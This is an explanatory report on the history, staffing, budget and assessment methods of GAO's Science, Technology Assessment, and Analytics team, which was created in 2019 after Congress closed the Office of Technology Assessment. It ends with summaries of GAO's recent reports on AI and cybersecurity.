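# GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team: How It Was Created in 2019 and What It Became

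## Why Congress asked GAO for a new science office

The Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) is the part of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that studies science and technology for Congress. GAO created it in January 2019, largely from existing staff. A few months earlier, congressional appropriators had encouraged GAO to give this work a more prominent office. In the same document, they ordered an outside study of whether Congress needed a separate science agency. Both requests stem from Congress's decision in 1995 to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had previously done this work.

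### The advisers Congress already had

GAO, founded in 1921, is primarily an auditor. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations, 2019* (2018), its staff check whether federal agencies spend money efficiently and whether programs meet their goals, investigate wrongdoing, issue legal decisions and lay out policy options. Its best-known product is the performance audit, which follows government auditing standards to assess how well a program works and usually ends in recommendations.

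The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a unit of the Library of Congress, has about 600 people, roughly half of them analysts and attorneys. It answers questions from members of Congress and their staff, most of them within hours, days or weeks, and much of that work stays confidential.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private nonprofits, the oldest of which Congress chartered in 1863. They assemble committees of unpaid experts who try to agree on a report. Peter Blair, who ran one of their divisions, told a House committee in 2006 that an average study took 18 months, and that the contract for a study mandated by Congress often took another six to nine months. GAO has had a standing contract with the National Academies since 2001 and uses it to find and convene experts.

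None of the three had technology assessment as its main job. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) finds no single authoritative definition of the term. Broadly, a technology assessment is a study of what a technology can do, its likely effects on society and the policy choices it raises. An auditor looking at border inspections would ask whether the program catches the people it should. In its first technology assessment, in 2002, GAO by contrast asked what biometric technologies could do at the border and what they would mean for privacy and civil liberties. An auditor also needs a standard to measure a program against, and no such standard exists for a technology that hardly anyone uses yet.

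### OTA, 1972 to 1995

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they had to judge technical programs on the word of the agencies that wanted money for them. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies." That year Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the good and bad effects new technologies might have.

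A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw OTA. The agency could begin an assessment only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if its director decided on one in consultation with the board. Its reports set out choices for Congress without recommending any of them. For most of its last decade, OTA had a ceiling of 143 staff and also hired many contractors. Its appropriation for fiscal 1995 was $21.3 million. CRS counts about 750 OTA publications, including background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

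The most common complaint, from both supporters and opponents, was that OTA was slow. Its assessments generally took 18 months or longer, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, recalled in 2001 that they often arrived after Congress had decided. Some conservatives also thought the agency was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit President Reagan's missile defense plan. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, responded much later that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as its backers claimed.

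In 1995, Congress was looking for cuts to its own budget and accepted the argument that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee for legislative branch spending, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and GAO could do the same thing. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO was an organization of auditors and accountants, "not scientists." The House adopted an amendment to move OTA's functions to CRS, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would badly harm CRS, and the transfer never became law. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to shut down.

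Congress did not repeal the 1972 act, so OTA still legally exists, and Congress could probably revive it with an appropriation alone. That is why most later attempts to revive it were amendments to spending bills.

### GAO inherits some of the work

In 1995 the House appropriators had named CRS, GAO, the National Academy of Sciences and universities as possible replacements for OTA. Congress tried the National Academies first. By Blair's figures, the number of studies it requested from them rose from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, then dropped back within a few years. In 1999 CRS dispersed most of its science analysts among its other policy units. Blair thinks this diluted its coverage of science, but CRS management thought it made the analysis more complete.

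That left GAO, which set up a small center for technology and engineering in 2000. The next year, a House–Senate conference committee told it to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot technology assessment, and three senators suggested border control as the subject. GAO followed its regular audit processes and added two meetings, arranged through the National Academies, where 35 outside experts advised it. It published the resulting report, on biometrics for border control, in November 2002.

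Congress then wavered for several years. Senate appropriators announced $1 million for three more studies, but the final law did not include the money. In 2004, bills to give GAO a technology assessment role in statute died in committee, and the House rejected an amendment that would have given GAO $30 million for a science and technology center. The Senate committee also restricted future assessments to subjects that leaders in both chambers supported.

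In 2007, the Senate committee recommended a permanent technology assessment function in GAO, saying it had decided against a separate entity because of budget constraints. The final law for fiscal 2008 let GAO spend up to $2.5 million of its salaries and expenses money on assessments, less than an eighth of OTA's last full-year budget even before adjusting for inflation. GAO created the post of Chief Scientist at about the same time.

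It is debatable how firmly the 2008 provision established the program. In its plan for the new team, GAO (2019) wrote that Congress had authorized the program "on a permanent basis." CRS says that Congress has never given GAO statutory authority to conduct technology assessments and has guided the work through committee reports. Both accounts can be true if the provision only permitted spending, which is how GAO's own paraphrase of it reads.

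GAO produced about one technology assessment a year. CRS lists 14 from 2002 through 2018, on subjects from climate engineering to the Internet of Things, with a gap of five years after April 2005 and another of almost four after September 2011. GAO's own 2019 table has 19 entries, but these include summaries of expert forums, a survey supplement and a shortened edition of one report. In their report for fiscal 2015, Senate appropriators blamed tight budgets for the program's limited scale.

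### The campaign to revive OTA

In 2001 and 2003, Holt introduced bills to reestablish OTA, with 87 and 65 cosponsors, and he later tried to do so through amendments to spending bills. Representative Mark Takano of California took over the effort. In 2016 he proposed taking $2.5 million from the Architect of the Capitol's budget to restart the agency, but the House rejected the proposal 223 to 179. He lost again in 2017, and in 2018 the House rejected a similar amendment to the fiscal 2019 spending bill. Representative Bill Foster's April 2018 resolution in favor of reviving OTA had 21 cosponsors, up from 14 for his version two years earlier.

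The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2018 that reviving OTA was the easiest way for Congress to improve its grasp of technology policy. In R Street's *GAO versus the ghost of OTA* (2019), Kevin Kosar, one of the campaigners, described a race between advocates of reviving OTA and advocates of strengthening GAO. He thought clumsy questioning at congressional hearings about social media had helped the case for giving Congress more expert staff.

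Critics of relying on GAO objected mostly to its culture. According to Kosar, they argued that an agency built around audits and legal opinions thinks differently from one staffed by scientists. A 2018 *Washington Post* editorial made a similar point and added that GAO lacked a large permanent staff of subject experts legislators could build relationships with. The critics also said that GAO worked mainly for committee chairs, whereas OTA had helped individual members and their staff. That contrast holds for briefings and informal advice but is weaker for full assessments, which ordinary members could not commission from OTA either.

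GAO's supporters could point to its existing office and its reputation for careful, nonpartisan work. They also avoided a fight over OTA, which many Republicans remembered as an agency that made liberal policies look scientific. Tim Persons, GAO's chief scientist, saw no gap to fill: "We've been doing that OTA mission since 2002." That may be fair as a description of GAO's methods, but it is hard to accept as a description of scale, since GAO produced only about one assessment a year. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, sided with GAO after the new team's launch. Its *GAO Reforms to Expand Science and Technology Activities Offer Promise* called the change "a promising start."

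In its fiscal 2019 budget request, GAO also asked for more staff, partly to work on "rapidly evolving science and technology issues." House appropriators repeated the phrase when they explained their own funding level for the agency.

### What the 2018 reports asked for

When an appropriations committee sends a spending bill to the floor, it attaches a report explaining the bill and what it expects of agencies. If the two chambers pass different bills, a conference committee with members from both writes a final version and its own report. In 2018 the House and Senate committees responded differently to the campaign in their reports.

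The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2019* (2018) acknowledged "dozens of requests" to restore OTA's funding and responded by directing CRS to hire the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) or a similar body to do a study. NAPA is a congressionally chartered nonprofit that advises on how government runs. The Senate committee asked GAO directly for a new office and also called for a NAPA study of its own design.

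| | House report 115-696 (May 2018) | Senate report 115-274 (June 2018) | Conference report 115-929 (September 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New science office in GAO | No request | Committee "encourages" GAO to create one | Conferees "encourage" GAO to create one |
| Plan for the office | No request | GAO must send one within 180 days of enactment | Same as Senate |
| Who hires the outside reviewer | CRS | GAO | CRS |
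| What the reviewer studies | Existing resources, the need for a separate entity, and whether it would duplicate services | Past and current efforts, including OTA's, and options that include reestablishing earlier agencies | Same as House |

Graves (Lincoln Network), Kosar (R Street Institute) and Schuman (Demand Progress), whose groups wanted Congress to have more expertise, noticed that the House and Senate studies didn't match. They wrote to the leaders of both subcommittees and asked them to settle which agency would be responsible and what the study should cover. The conferees, who filed their report on September 10 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* overview of that year's bills, took the office from the Senate and the study from the House. In doing so, they dropped the Senate's explicit instruction to evaluate OTA and to consider bringing back earlier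 agencies. The House wording mentioned only "a separate entity," which left the reviewer much freer to pass over OTA.

The conferees agreed on an appropriation for GAO close to what the Senate committee had proposed. The House committee had proposed keeping it at $579 million, and the Senate committee had proposed raising it to just under $590 million. During the final House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 5895* (2018), Representative Jeff Fortenberry said the agreed amount was about $589 million and would let GAO hire 130 people. He said they would help with GAO's oversight work and did not mention science.

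The Senate committee and the conferees *encouraged* GAO to create the office and, in consecutive sentences, *directed* it to send a plan. In report language, an agency may decline to do what a committee encourages but is expected to do what it directs. Since the two verbs appear side by side, the choice was almost certainly deliberate. GAO also wrote "encouraged," although it had the most to gain from claiming a mandate. The texts don't support later accounts, including NAPA's, that Congress directed GAO to reorganize. CRS writes that the conferees "directed" the reorganization, but then reprints the paragraph that contains "encourage."

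Neither the direction nor the encouragement was legally binding, because both were in the report and only the text of an act binds an agency. In the same debate, Representative Nita Lowey, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, dismissed a passage about veterans' health care as "nonbinding report language." Agencies still tend to comply, because the committees that write the reports also write the next year's budget. The encouragement was also useful to GAO because the Senate Appropriations Committee required agencies to notify it before they moved staff or money to create new units, and an invitation to create one was close to advance approval.

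The conferees had encouraged GAO to build an office before a reviewer had considered whether Congress needed a different body for the job. Kosar complained that GAO was acting as though Congress had already decided, and he urged the appropriators to say publicly that they had not.

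## The launch in January 2019 and the team's growth since

Congress had given GAO until March 20, 2019, to submit its plan for a science office, according to First Branch Forecast's *The Leg Branch Approps To-Do List for FY 2019*. GAO opened the office before it sent the plan. On January 29, GAO (2019) announced that it was combining its technology assessment work and its evaluation of science programs in "a single, more prominent office," almost the same words the appropriators had used. Comptroller General Gene Dodaro, who headed GAO, had directed the change, according to *Science and Technology*, GAO's testimony to the House science committee that December.

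Timothy Persons and John Neumann jointly ran the new team as managing directors, the title GAO gives to the heads of its teams. Persons was also GAO's Chief Scientist, and Neumann had been a director on the team that audits natural resources and environmental programs. STAA became the fifteenth of GAO's mission teams, the units that carry out its audits and studies. Other teams cover subjects such as health care, defense and education.

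GAO submitted the plan in March and published it on April 10, according to its *Building Capacity in Science & Technology* (2019). By mid-March, GAO staff had held more than 30 meetings and workshops about the team with congressional committees, universities, scientific societies and policy groups, including the Lincoln Network.

### The four groups

The Technology Assessment and Technical Assistance group came from the Center for Science, Technology, and Engineering, the successor to a small center GAO had set up in 2000. Its staff were scientists and engineers, including chemists, physicists and a geologist. By GAO's account, before the move they had produced one to three major technology assessments and one to three audits a year. They had also provided scientific help for more than 100 other GAO reports annually and answered questions from members and committees of Congress. In the plan,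 GAO promised to designate staff who would focus mainly on assessments and technical assistance.

The Science and Technology Program Oversight group came from Neumann's old team, Natural Resources and Environment. Its policy analysts do performance audits of how federal agencies manage research money, protect intellectual property and move inventions from government laboratories into companies. They had been issuing nine or more audits a year and also helped with technology assessments. This side of the team has grown a great deal. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), an update for Congress published that March, STAA issued 23 audit reports in fiscal 2024. Its audits since 2019 contained 210 recommendations, and agencies had carried out 94 of them.

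The Engineering Sciences group also came from the Center for Science, Technology, and Engineering, but its work is closer to auditing than to technology assessment. GAO publishes guides to estimating a large project's cost, scheduling the project and judging whether its technology is mature enough to use. The group's operations research analysts check agencies' estimates and schedules against those guides, usually for an audit that another GAO team is leading. Using the cost guide, for example, GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency was leaving the military services' operating and support costs out of its estimates, so Congress could not see what it was committing to pay. GAO (2022) counted 78 reports that the group had contributed to since 2019.

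Only the Innovation Lab was new. GAO called it an "audit innovation lab" in its launch statement. Its data scientists and statisticians try out new analytical methods and build tools, mainly for auditors. GAO founded the lab in 2019, staffed it in 2020 and had 15 people there by March 2025. In 2021 the lab helped produce a framework for checking whether agencies use artificial intelligence responsibly, and the White House posted the framework on its AI website as guidance for agencies. The lab has also built a simulator that lets officials design identity checks for an imaginary benefit program and see how many improper payments get through. It made another tool for GAO's own use, which tracks activity in Congress and matches it with related GAO reports.

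Only one of the four groups had technology assessment as a main job. OTA did little else, so comparing the two by total headcount would overstate how many people at STAA write assessments.

### Staff in post and staff on paper

The functions that moved into STAA had 49 full-time-equivalent staff. GAO initially aimed for 70 by the end of fiscal 2019 on September 30, and wrote that "as many as 100 to 140 total staff may be needed in future years," depending on how much work Congress requested. It estimated that the team's salaries and benefits would cost about $15 million in fiscal 2020, well below OTA's entire budget in its last full year.

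According to the plan, STAA started with 49 people and aimed to have 70 by the autumn, but some accounts give 70 as the starting figure. One of the earliest, *What to expect from GAO's new science and tech team* (2019), described "a team of 70 staffers at launch" and plans to double that number. The Foundation for American Innovation, then called the Lincoln Network, published it four days after the launch. Twice 70 is 140, the top of GAO's long-term range, so the author had probably heard GAO's planning numbers and mistaken the first target for the starting figure.

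It is less clear whether GAO reached 70 on time. In December 2019, GAO told the House science committee that STAA's staff level was "about one-half" of what the April plan had outlined (*Science and Technology*, 2019). The team had 59 people with a master's degree or doctorate in November, already more than half of 100, so GAO must have been measuring against the upper figure of 140. That would put the team at around 70, so it either met the target or narrowly missed it.

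Most of the growth came in the next two years. GAO told Congress that the additional positions in its fiscal 2021 budget request would go mainly to STAA and to appropriations lawyers. The table compares the staff numbers GAO has reported with its forecasts.

| Date | Staff reported | GAO's target or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 49 | 70 by September 2019; possibly 100 to 140 later |
| Fiscal 2020 | 98 | – |
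| Fiscal 2021 | 116 | – |
| July 2022 | 129 | 149 by September 2022 |
| Fiscal 2023 | – | 165 |
| 2025 | – | 175 |

At the launch, GAO said it would double its science and technology workforce "over the next few years." By its own figures, it had done so by fiscal 2020 and entered the 100 to 140 range a year later. The comparison slightly overstates the growth because the 2019 staffing chart left out two managing directors and five administrative and support staff, while the 2022 chart has a category for administration and management. Counted the same way, the starting number was probably nearer 56.

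The last reported count of the team's staff was 129, in July 2022. GAO expected to have 149 by the end of that September. That forecast may have come true, but there is reason to doubt it, because the team would have had to add 20 people in about eleven weeks after growing by only 13 since fiscal 2021. In the March 2025 update, GAO wrote that staffing had "increased from 49 in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025." Because 175 is a projection rather than a count, it shows that GAO intended to expand the team well past its original range, but not whether it did.

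GAO's separate Information Technology and Cybersecurity team also gained from the new interest in technology. It planned to add 30 to 35 people in fiscal 2019, more than the 21 planned for STAA, and GAO reported hiring 32. The two teams' planned hires made up fewer than half of the 130 expected from the 2019 appropriation.

The recruits partly answered Senator Inouye's old objection that GAO lacked scientists. By July 2022, 32 of STAA's staff had doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. According to the 2025 update, the team had 42 PhDs, with specialties such as microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. GAO was slower to bring in temporary specialists. In the 2019 plan, it said it was exploring ways to borrow experts from universities and elsewhere for particular projects, but in September 2022 it was still preparing to appoint its first science and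 technology fellows.

### From two managing directors to one

The four groups had become less distinct by 2022. Karen Howard, an environmental chemist, directed science assessments. Brian Bothwell directed both engineering and technology assessments and the best-practice guides, so one director now covered work from two of the original groups. Candice Wright ran program oversight, and Taka Ariga ran the Innovation Lab. GAO had also added a director for communications and operations, Jess Smith. The Polaris Council, the outside advisory board that GAO had promised in the plan, first met in 2020.

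Persons left after the September 2022 update to join the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Howard served as acting Chief Scientist while GAO searched for a successor, according to FedScoop's *GAO names Karen Howard as acting chief scientist*. On December 4, 2023, GAO (2023) announced that it had appointed Sterling Thomas, who had been chief scientist at Noblis, a nonprofit research institute. Thomas has a doctorate in integrated life sciences and had worked on synthetic biology and on using AI to detect cyberattacks.

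Persons was both Chief Scientist and managing director of STAA, while his successor, Thomas, is only Chief Scientist, although GAO said at his appointment that he would help lead the team's work. In Federal News Network's *Meet the new chief scientist at the government's premier oversight agency*, Thomas said his predecessor had dealt with much of GAO but had been "really focused" on STAA, and that this was part of what had changed. Thomas holds weekly office hours for congressional staff in a House office building.

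Neumann has therefore run STAA alone since at least March 2025, and GAO's latest organization chart, published in July 2026, still lists him as its head (GAO 2026). Critics of GAO's auditing culture might note that, of the two original leaders, the one from the audit side now manages the team. But he has been in charge since the first day, and that continuity probably helped the team as it more than doubled in size in three years.

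### The fight over GAO's budget

GAO requested $933 million for fiscal 2026, a 15 percent increase, and planned to spend part of it on science and technology, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Wants 15% Budget Jump for Staff, Adds Fraud, Cyber Work*. House Republicans instead proposed cutting its budget by 48 percent, from $811.9 million to $415 million. The House subcommittee for legislative branch spending approved the cut 6 to 4 in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*. The full committee approved the bill 34 to 28 later that week in a party-line vote, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025).

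GAO investigates whether presidents have unlawfully withheld money that Congress appropriated, and it had been investigating the Trump administration. Democrats on the subcommittee said the cut reflected the White House's anger over those investigations. OTA lost its funding in a debate about whether Congress needed OTA, but STAA could have lost much of its funding in a dispute that had little to do with science. This is a risk of placing science advice inside a larger agency with powerful opponents.

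It is unclear how much of STAA would have survived the cut. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reported that about 2,200 GAO employees could lose their jobs and that agency officials feared technology assessment might disappear. Such a loss is plausible for a cut of this size, since GAO would have had to fund audits required by law first. But the center was arguing for the return of OTA, and its article wrongly traces STAA to a 2019 order from a House select committee, so its account of officials' fears is weak evidence on its own.

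The cut did not become law. Senate appropriators voted 26 to 1 in July for a bill without it, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025), and Congress eventually gave GAO the same $811.9 million as the year before. A flat budget still meant fewer staff, because pay and benefits kept rising. GAO had 3,556 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 and budgeted for 3,353 in fiscal 2026. In April 2026, Orice Williams Brown, who became acting Comptroller General after Dodaro retired in 2025, gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). She said GAO expected to fall to 3,210 in fiscal 2027 even if Congress granted its full request of $860 million. The request was 5.9 percent above the 2026 appropriation, but GAO expected its income from other sources, such as fees and special oversight funds, to drop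 by $41 million, so its total resources would rise by less than 1 percent.

Many employees left through early retirement or buyouts. More than 120 accepted the first round of offers and about 45 more had applied for the next, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. Brown told House appropriators that the losses were spread across the agency and that GAO might take longer to start new work. She singled out only the information technology group, not STAA.

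The effect on STAA is hard to see from outside GAO because the agency's budget tables divide spending into items such as human capital and infrastructure operations, with no line for any mission team. If the team reached 175 people and then lost a tenth of them, as GAO as a whole expected to do between fiscal 2025 and 2027, it would have just under 160, still above the range in the 2019 plan. That figure is hypothetical, and the better evidence is that the work continued: Brown named emerging science and technology as one of GAO's five priorities for fiscal 2027, and GAO published a new paper on technology trends the same month she testified.

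House Republicans tried again to cut GAO's budget in 2026. In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a fiscal 2027 bill that would give GAO $611.9 million, $200 million less than it had (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026). The committee's Democrats estimated that this would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *House Republicans Advance Legislative Branch Funding Bill*, 2026). On November 12, Senate Republicans released a draft that would provide $860 million, the amount GAO had asked for. When Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) was published, neither version had become law, and GAO was operating on stopgap funding due to expire on December 11, 2026.

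GAO also had no permanent head. Heller reported that Republicans were trying to confirm one before Democrats took control of Congress. Dodaro set up STAA on his own authority, so his successor, who will serve a 15-year term, could reorganize it in the same way.

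## How the team makes a technology assessment

Either chamber of Congress can order a technology assessment, and a committee can request one on a subject within its jurisdiction. The Comptroller General can also have GAO's scientists start one that nobody in Congress has requested. The same rules apply to audits, as GAO explained in its 2019 plan for the team.

That list does not include individual senators and representatives. GAO handles requests under its Congressional Protocols, which require it to prioritize some requests over others. It drew up the protocols in consultation with Congress in 2000 and last revised them in 2017. In the plan, GAO said the protocols help it respond to committee leaders of both parties. Chairs and ranking members (the senior minority-party members of committees) also meet regularly with the Comptroller General to discuss their priorities. A junior member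 who wants a full assessment has to interest one of those leaders in the subject or hope that GAO takes it up on its own.

Junior members can get smaller kinds of help directly, such as a briefing, questions for a hearing witness or comments on a draft bill. By its own count, GAO gave more than 90 technical consultations through STAA in 2024, to over a dozen committees and more than 20 members or their staff. The same year, GAO began assigning senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who do not lead a committee or subcommittee, and the officials contacted over 150 of those members.

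Assessments depend on the Comptroller General's initiative more than most of GAO's work does. In fiscal 2018, GAO spent 97 percent of its project resources on work that Congress had requested or the law required, and 3 percent on work it started itself. But GAO wrote in 2025 that it "often" begins technology assessments on its own, to anticipate the needs of several committees. It aimed its 2023 assessment of fusion energy at four committees and eight individual members who had expressed interest. Starting its own assessments lets STAA study a technology before any committee has a pressing reason to ask, and gives ordinary members a way to influence what it studies. Self-initiated assessments are also easy to postpone, because requests and legal mandates take priority and GAO has been losing staff.

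### From first meeting to outside review

GAO published a handbook for its assessment teams in December 2019, took comments on it for a year and issued a revised edition, *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). To write the handbook, GAO staff reviewed 20 of the agency's own assessments and 12 other reports in which it had weighed policy options, and read some of OTA's reports. The assessment process has four phases, which follow the outline of a GAO audit with extra steps for outside experts and policy options.

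In the first phase, initiation, the team discusses the scope with any members who asked for the work. It considers how far the technology has developed and whether policy options would be appropriate.

In the second phase, design, the team reads the literature, talks to agency officials, chooses its methods and writes a work plan that its advisers and the requesters can agree on. It also looks for outside experts, sometimes through the National Academies, and may ask them to review the draft later. GAO tells teams to write down what they have left out, because the scope can determine the conclusions.

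A team that wants to offer policy options also needs a "policy objective," a statement of what the options are supposed to achieve. In GAO's 2020 assessment of 5G wireless networks, the objective was to achieve the networks' expected capabilities and uses in the United States. Teams have to avoid wording that favors a single course of action, which is harder than it sounds. The 5G objective, for example, assumes that the country should want what 5G's backers expect of it.

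In the third phase, which GAO calls message development, the team collects and weighs evidence, drafts its findings and keeps consulting the experts, often at a one- or two-day meeting. The amount of original research varies a lot. For the 5G assessment, GAO sent a questionnaire to 146 stakeholders. For a 2019 assessment of irrigation in dry regions, it interviewed farmers, modeled water use in an illustrative watershed and ran regressions on Agriculture Department data.

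The last phase is external review, in which federal agencies and outside experts comment on the draft. GAO tries to include a balance of experts from industry, universities, government and nonprofits. GAO staff also check the facts, as they do for every GAO report. In practice the phases overlap, and teams revise the scope or the options as they learn more.

Most of this process would be familiar to a GAO auditor. The handbook mainly adds guidance on policy options and on problems that auditors meet less often, such as estimating effects that may be decades away. For these effects, GAO suggests giving high, middle and low estimates, or describing a best, likely and worst case. It also proposes publishing findings in several shorter reports when a full assessment would take too long.

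### Options instead of recommendations

| | Performance audit | Technology assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How well does a federal program work? | What can a technology do, what might it change, and what could policymakers do about it? |
| Standards | Government auditing standards | GAO's general quality rules and its standards for assessments |
| Review | More weight on comments from agencies | More weight on comments from outside experts |
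| Usual result | Recommendations to named agencies | Findings, often with policy options for policymakers in general |

Technology assessments are reviewed differently from audits because they cover different kinds of subjects. An agency under audit knows its own program and has to answer the recommendations, so its comments matter a great deal. No agency is in that position for fusion energy or deepfakes, and the people who know most about them usually work in universities or companies. Many of those people also have money or careers that depend on the technology, so balance among the reviewers matters.

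Before 2019, GAO's assessments discussed the policy implications of a technology but rarely listed possible responses. GAO began including policy options after members of Congress, their staff and outside experts asked it to do more during meetings about the new team. It defines policy options as a menu of actions that could increase a technology's benefits or reduce its problems. Teams compare the options on points such as cost, legal implications, ease of implementation and the risk of unintended consequences. They describe the advantages and drawbacks of each without ranking the options overall.

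The irrigation assessment, published in November 2019, was the first to include policy options, and three more had included them by early 2021. They have since become common, and GAO has also used them in other kinds of work. For example, the last step of its 2026 framework for comparing countries' competitiveness in AI includes developing policy options.

In its technology assessments, GAO offers policy options rather than recommendations, much as OTA did. Options suit new technologies because there may be no single agency able to act on a recommendation. They also keep GAO out of arguments over which policy is best, though OTA was still accused of bias.

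### An assessment of AI and cybersecurity

The most recent example on AI is GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026. GAO asked how AI has helped attackers, how defenders use it, what difficulties they have with it and what policymakers could do. The cover describes it as a report to "congressional addressees" and doesn't mention a request, so GAO may have started the work itself.

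The team reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multiday meeting of experts. For the policy options, it first looked for goals the government had already adopted, in sources such as federal laws, executive orders and national strategies. This is a sensible way to avoid appearing to take sides, but it ties the options to what officials already want.

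GAO found that AI lets attackers carry out attacks faster and on a larger scale, and write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other information. Some attackers now use AI agents, systems that can act with little human direction, to run several stages of an attack. In a February 2026 case, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory where AI agents tested malicious code against security products. GAO took both cases from industry reports.

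Defenders use AI to find flaws in source code and to sort through large amounts of network data. Their difficulties include a shortage of skilled staff, fragmented regulation and too little sharing of threat data. The most important problem may be the lack of widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images and other content) is at attack or defense. Without such criteria, an agency buying a security tool must rely mostly on the seller's claims, and GAO has little to measure. This probably helps explain why GAO's summary has so few numbers.

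GAO grouped 16 options under four goals:

- **Guidance and practices (four options):** for example, harmonize cybersecurity requirements and improve the sharing of information about threats.
- **Research (three options):** for example, expand the environments in which people can test AI.
- **Control of AI tools (seven options):** for example, require a person to authorize consequential actions that an AI system initiates, or keep rule-based tools or manual procedures ready in case the system fails.
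- **Workforce (two options):** keep up staff's existing security skills and strengthen their expertise in AI.

The 16 options differ greatly in how much they would change. One is better information sharing, which few people would object to. Another would restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it, which could keep many current products out of important security work. GAO puts both in the same list. It also counts legislatures, agencies, standards organizations and companies as policymakers, so a member of Congress still has to work out which options require a law.

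GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which was written in response to a request, looked at how generative AI affects people and the environment. It cited an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers used about 4 percent of US electricity in 2022 and could use 6 percent in 2026. Those figures cover all data centers, and GAO could not tell how much of the electricity went to generative AI because companies generally do not report it. One of GAO's options was to get developers to disclose their energy and water use, though it warned that they might refuse to release information they consider proprietary. Another was to encourage the use of existing frameworks for managing AI, including GAO's own. GAO also listed keeping the status quo, which was not among the 16 options in the cybersecurity report.

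Congress's use of these reports is hard to measure. GAO can count how many of its audit recommendations agencies have carried out, but assessments contain no recommendations. The cybersecurity report is also too new to have had much effect. The best evidence from earlier years is indirect. After the fusion assessment, GAO staff gave congressional staff technical advice on the subject, and during 2023 and 2024 GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills, including some on federal purchases of AI. This shows that Congress consults the people who write assessments, but it is weaker evidence that the assessments themselves change what Congress does.

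### The two-page alternative

Most congressional staff preparing for a hearing do not have time to read a full assessment. The 2025 report on generative AI is 47 pages long, according to 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water*, and the cybersecurity report has at least 49. In 2019 GAO introduced Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page summaries that typically take three months to produce. By February 2025 it had published 53 of them, compared with 32 full assessments since 2019. It was publishing about five full assessments a year, up from roughly one before STAA existed.

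A Spotlight explains what a technology is, how it works and how mature it is, then covers its opportunities, challenges and the policy questions it raises. One from March 2024 describes ways of detecting deepfakes, which are video, audio or images altered with AI. GAO warned that detection tools have limited effectiveness in real-world conditions and that exposing a fake may not stop it from spreading. A Spotlight like this has enough detail to help a member of Congress ask a company good questions at a hearing, but a member choosing between two bills would need a longer report.

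It is less clear how long a full assessment takes. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in the project database of a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, gives May 2026 as the start date, which would mean GAO finished in about six months. That would be very fast for a project with a multi-day expert meeting and an outside review, and the date may only be when someone added the entry. GAO lists the time needed to produce an assessment among its main challenges. It has also begun to publish shorter assessments, on subjects such as weather modification and the development of generative AI, to fill the gap between a Spotlight and a full study.

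### Can auditors do this work?

People who wanted OTA back argued that an audit agency looks backward, at money already spent and programs already running. GAO replies that assessments are a separate line of work, with their own methods, meant to give Congress foresight. It defines the task broadly, to include a technology's indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy. The summaries of its two recent AI assessments, however, mostly describe current uses, recent incidents and known obstacles, and the main forecast in the 2025 report comes from another organization. GAO's process allows a team to look far ahead but requires good evidence for every finding, and there is much less evidence about the future.

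The complaint about depth also has some support. 404 Media wrote that the 2025 report "amounts to a meta-analysis of existing data." That uses the term loosely, but GAO did rely on interviews, an expert meeting and published work, and took no measurements of its own. The irrigation assessment shows that GAO can do original analysis when the data exist. GAO also has a reason to keep assessments short, because people complained that OTA was slow. If Congress wants both speed and OTA's depth, it will need to pay for more staff, whether at GAO or another agency.

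The objection about shared staff is more practical. Before 2019, GAO's scientists divided their time between assessments and audits. GAO promised to let some of them specialize, and NAPA later proposed a dedicated core team. But GAO also plainly wants the two kinds of work to mix. It lists Kevin Walsh, a director in its Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, as one of the contacts for both AI assessments, and that team audits how agencies protect their systems.

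GAO says that putting scientists together with analysts who know how the government operates makes its advice more useful. This is convincing for cybersecurity, because someone who has audited agencies' defenses knows why they fail. It is less convincing for a technology like fusion, which has fewer government programs to learn from. People who work on both audits and assessments can also be pulled away from an assessment when a committee needs an audit, especially if GAO started the assessment on its own initiative.

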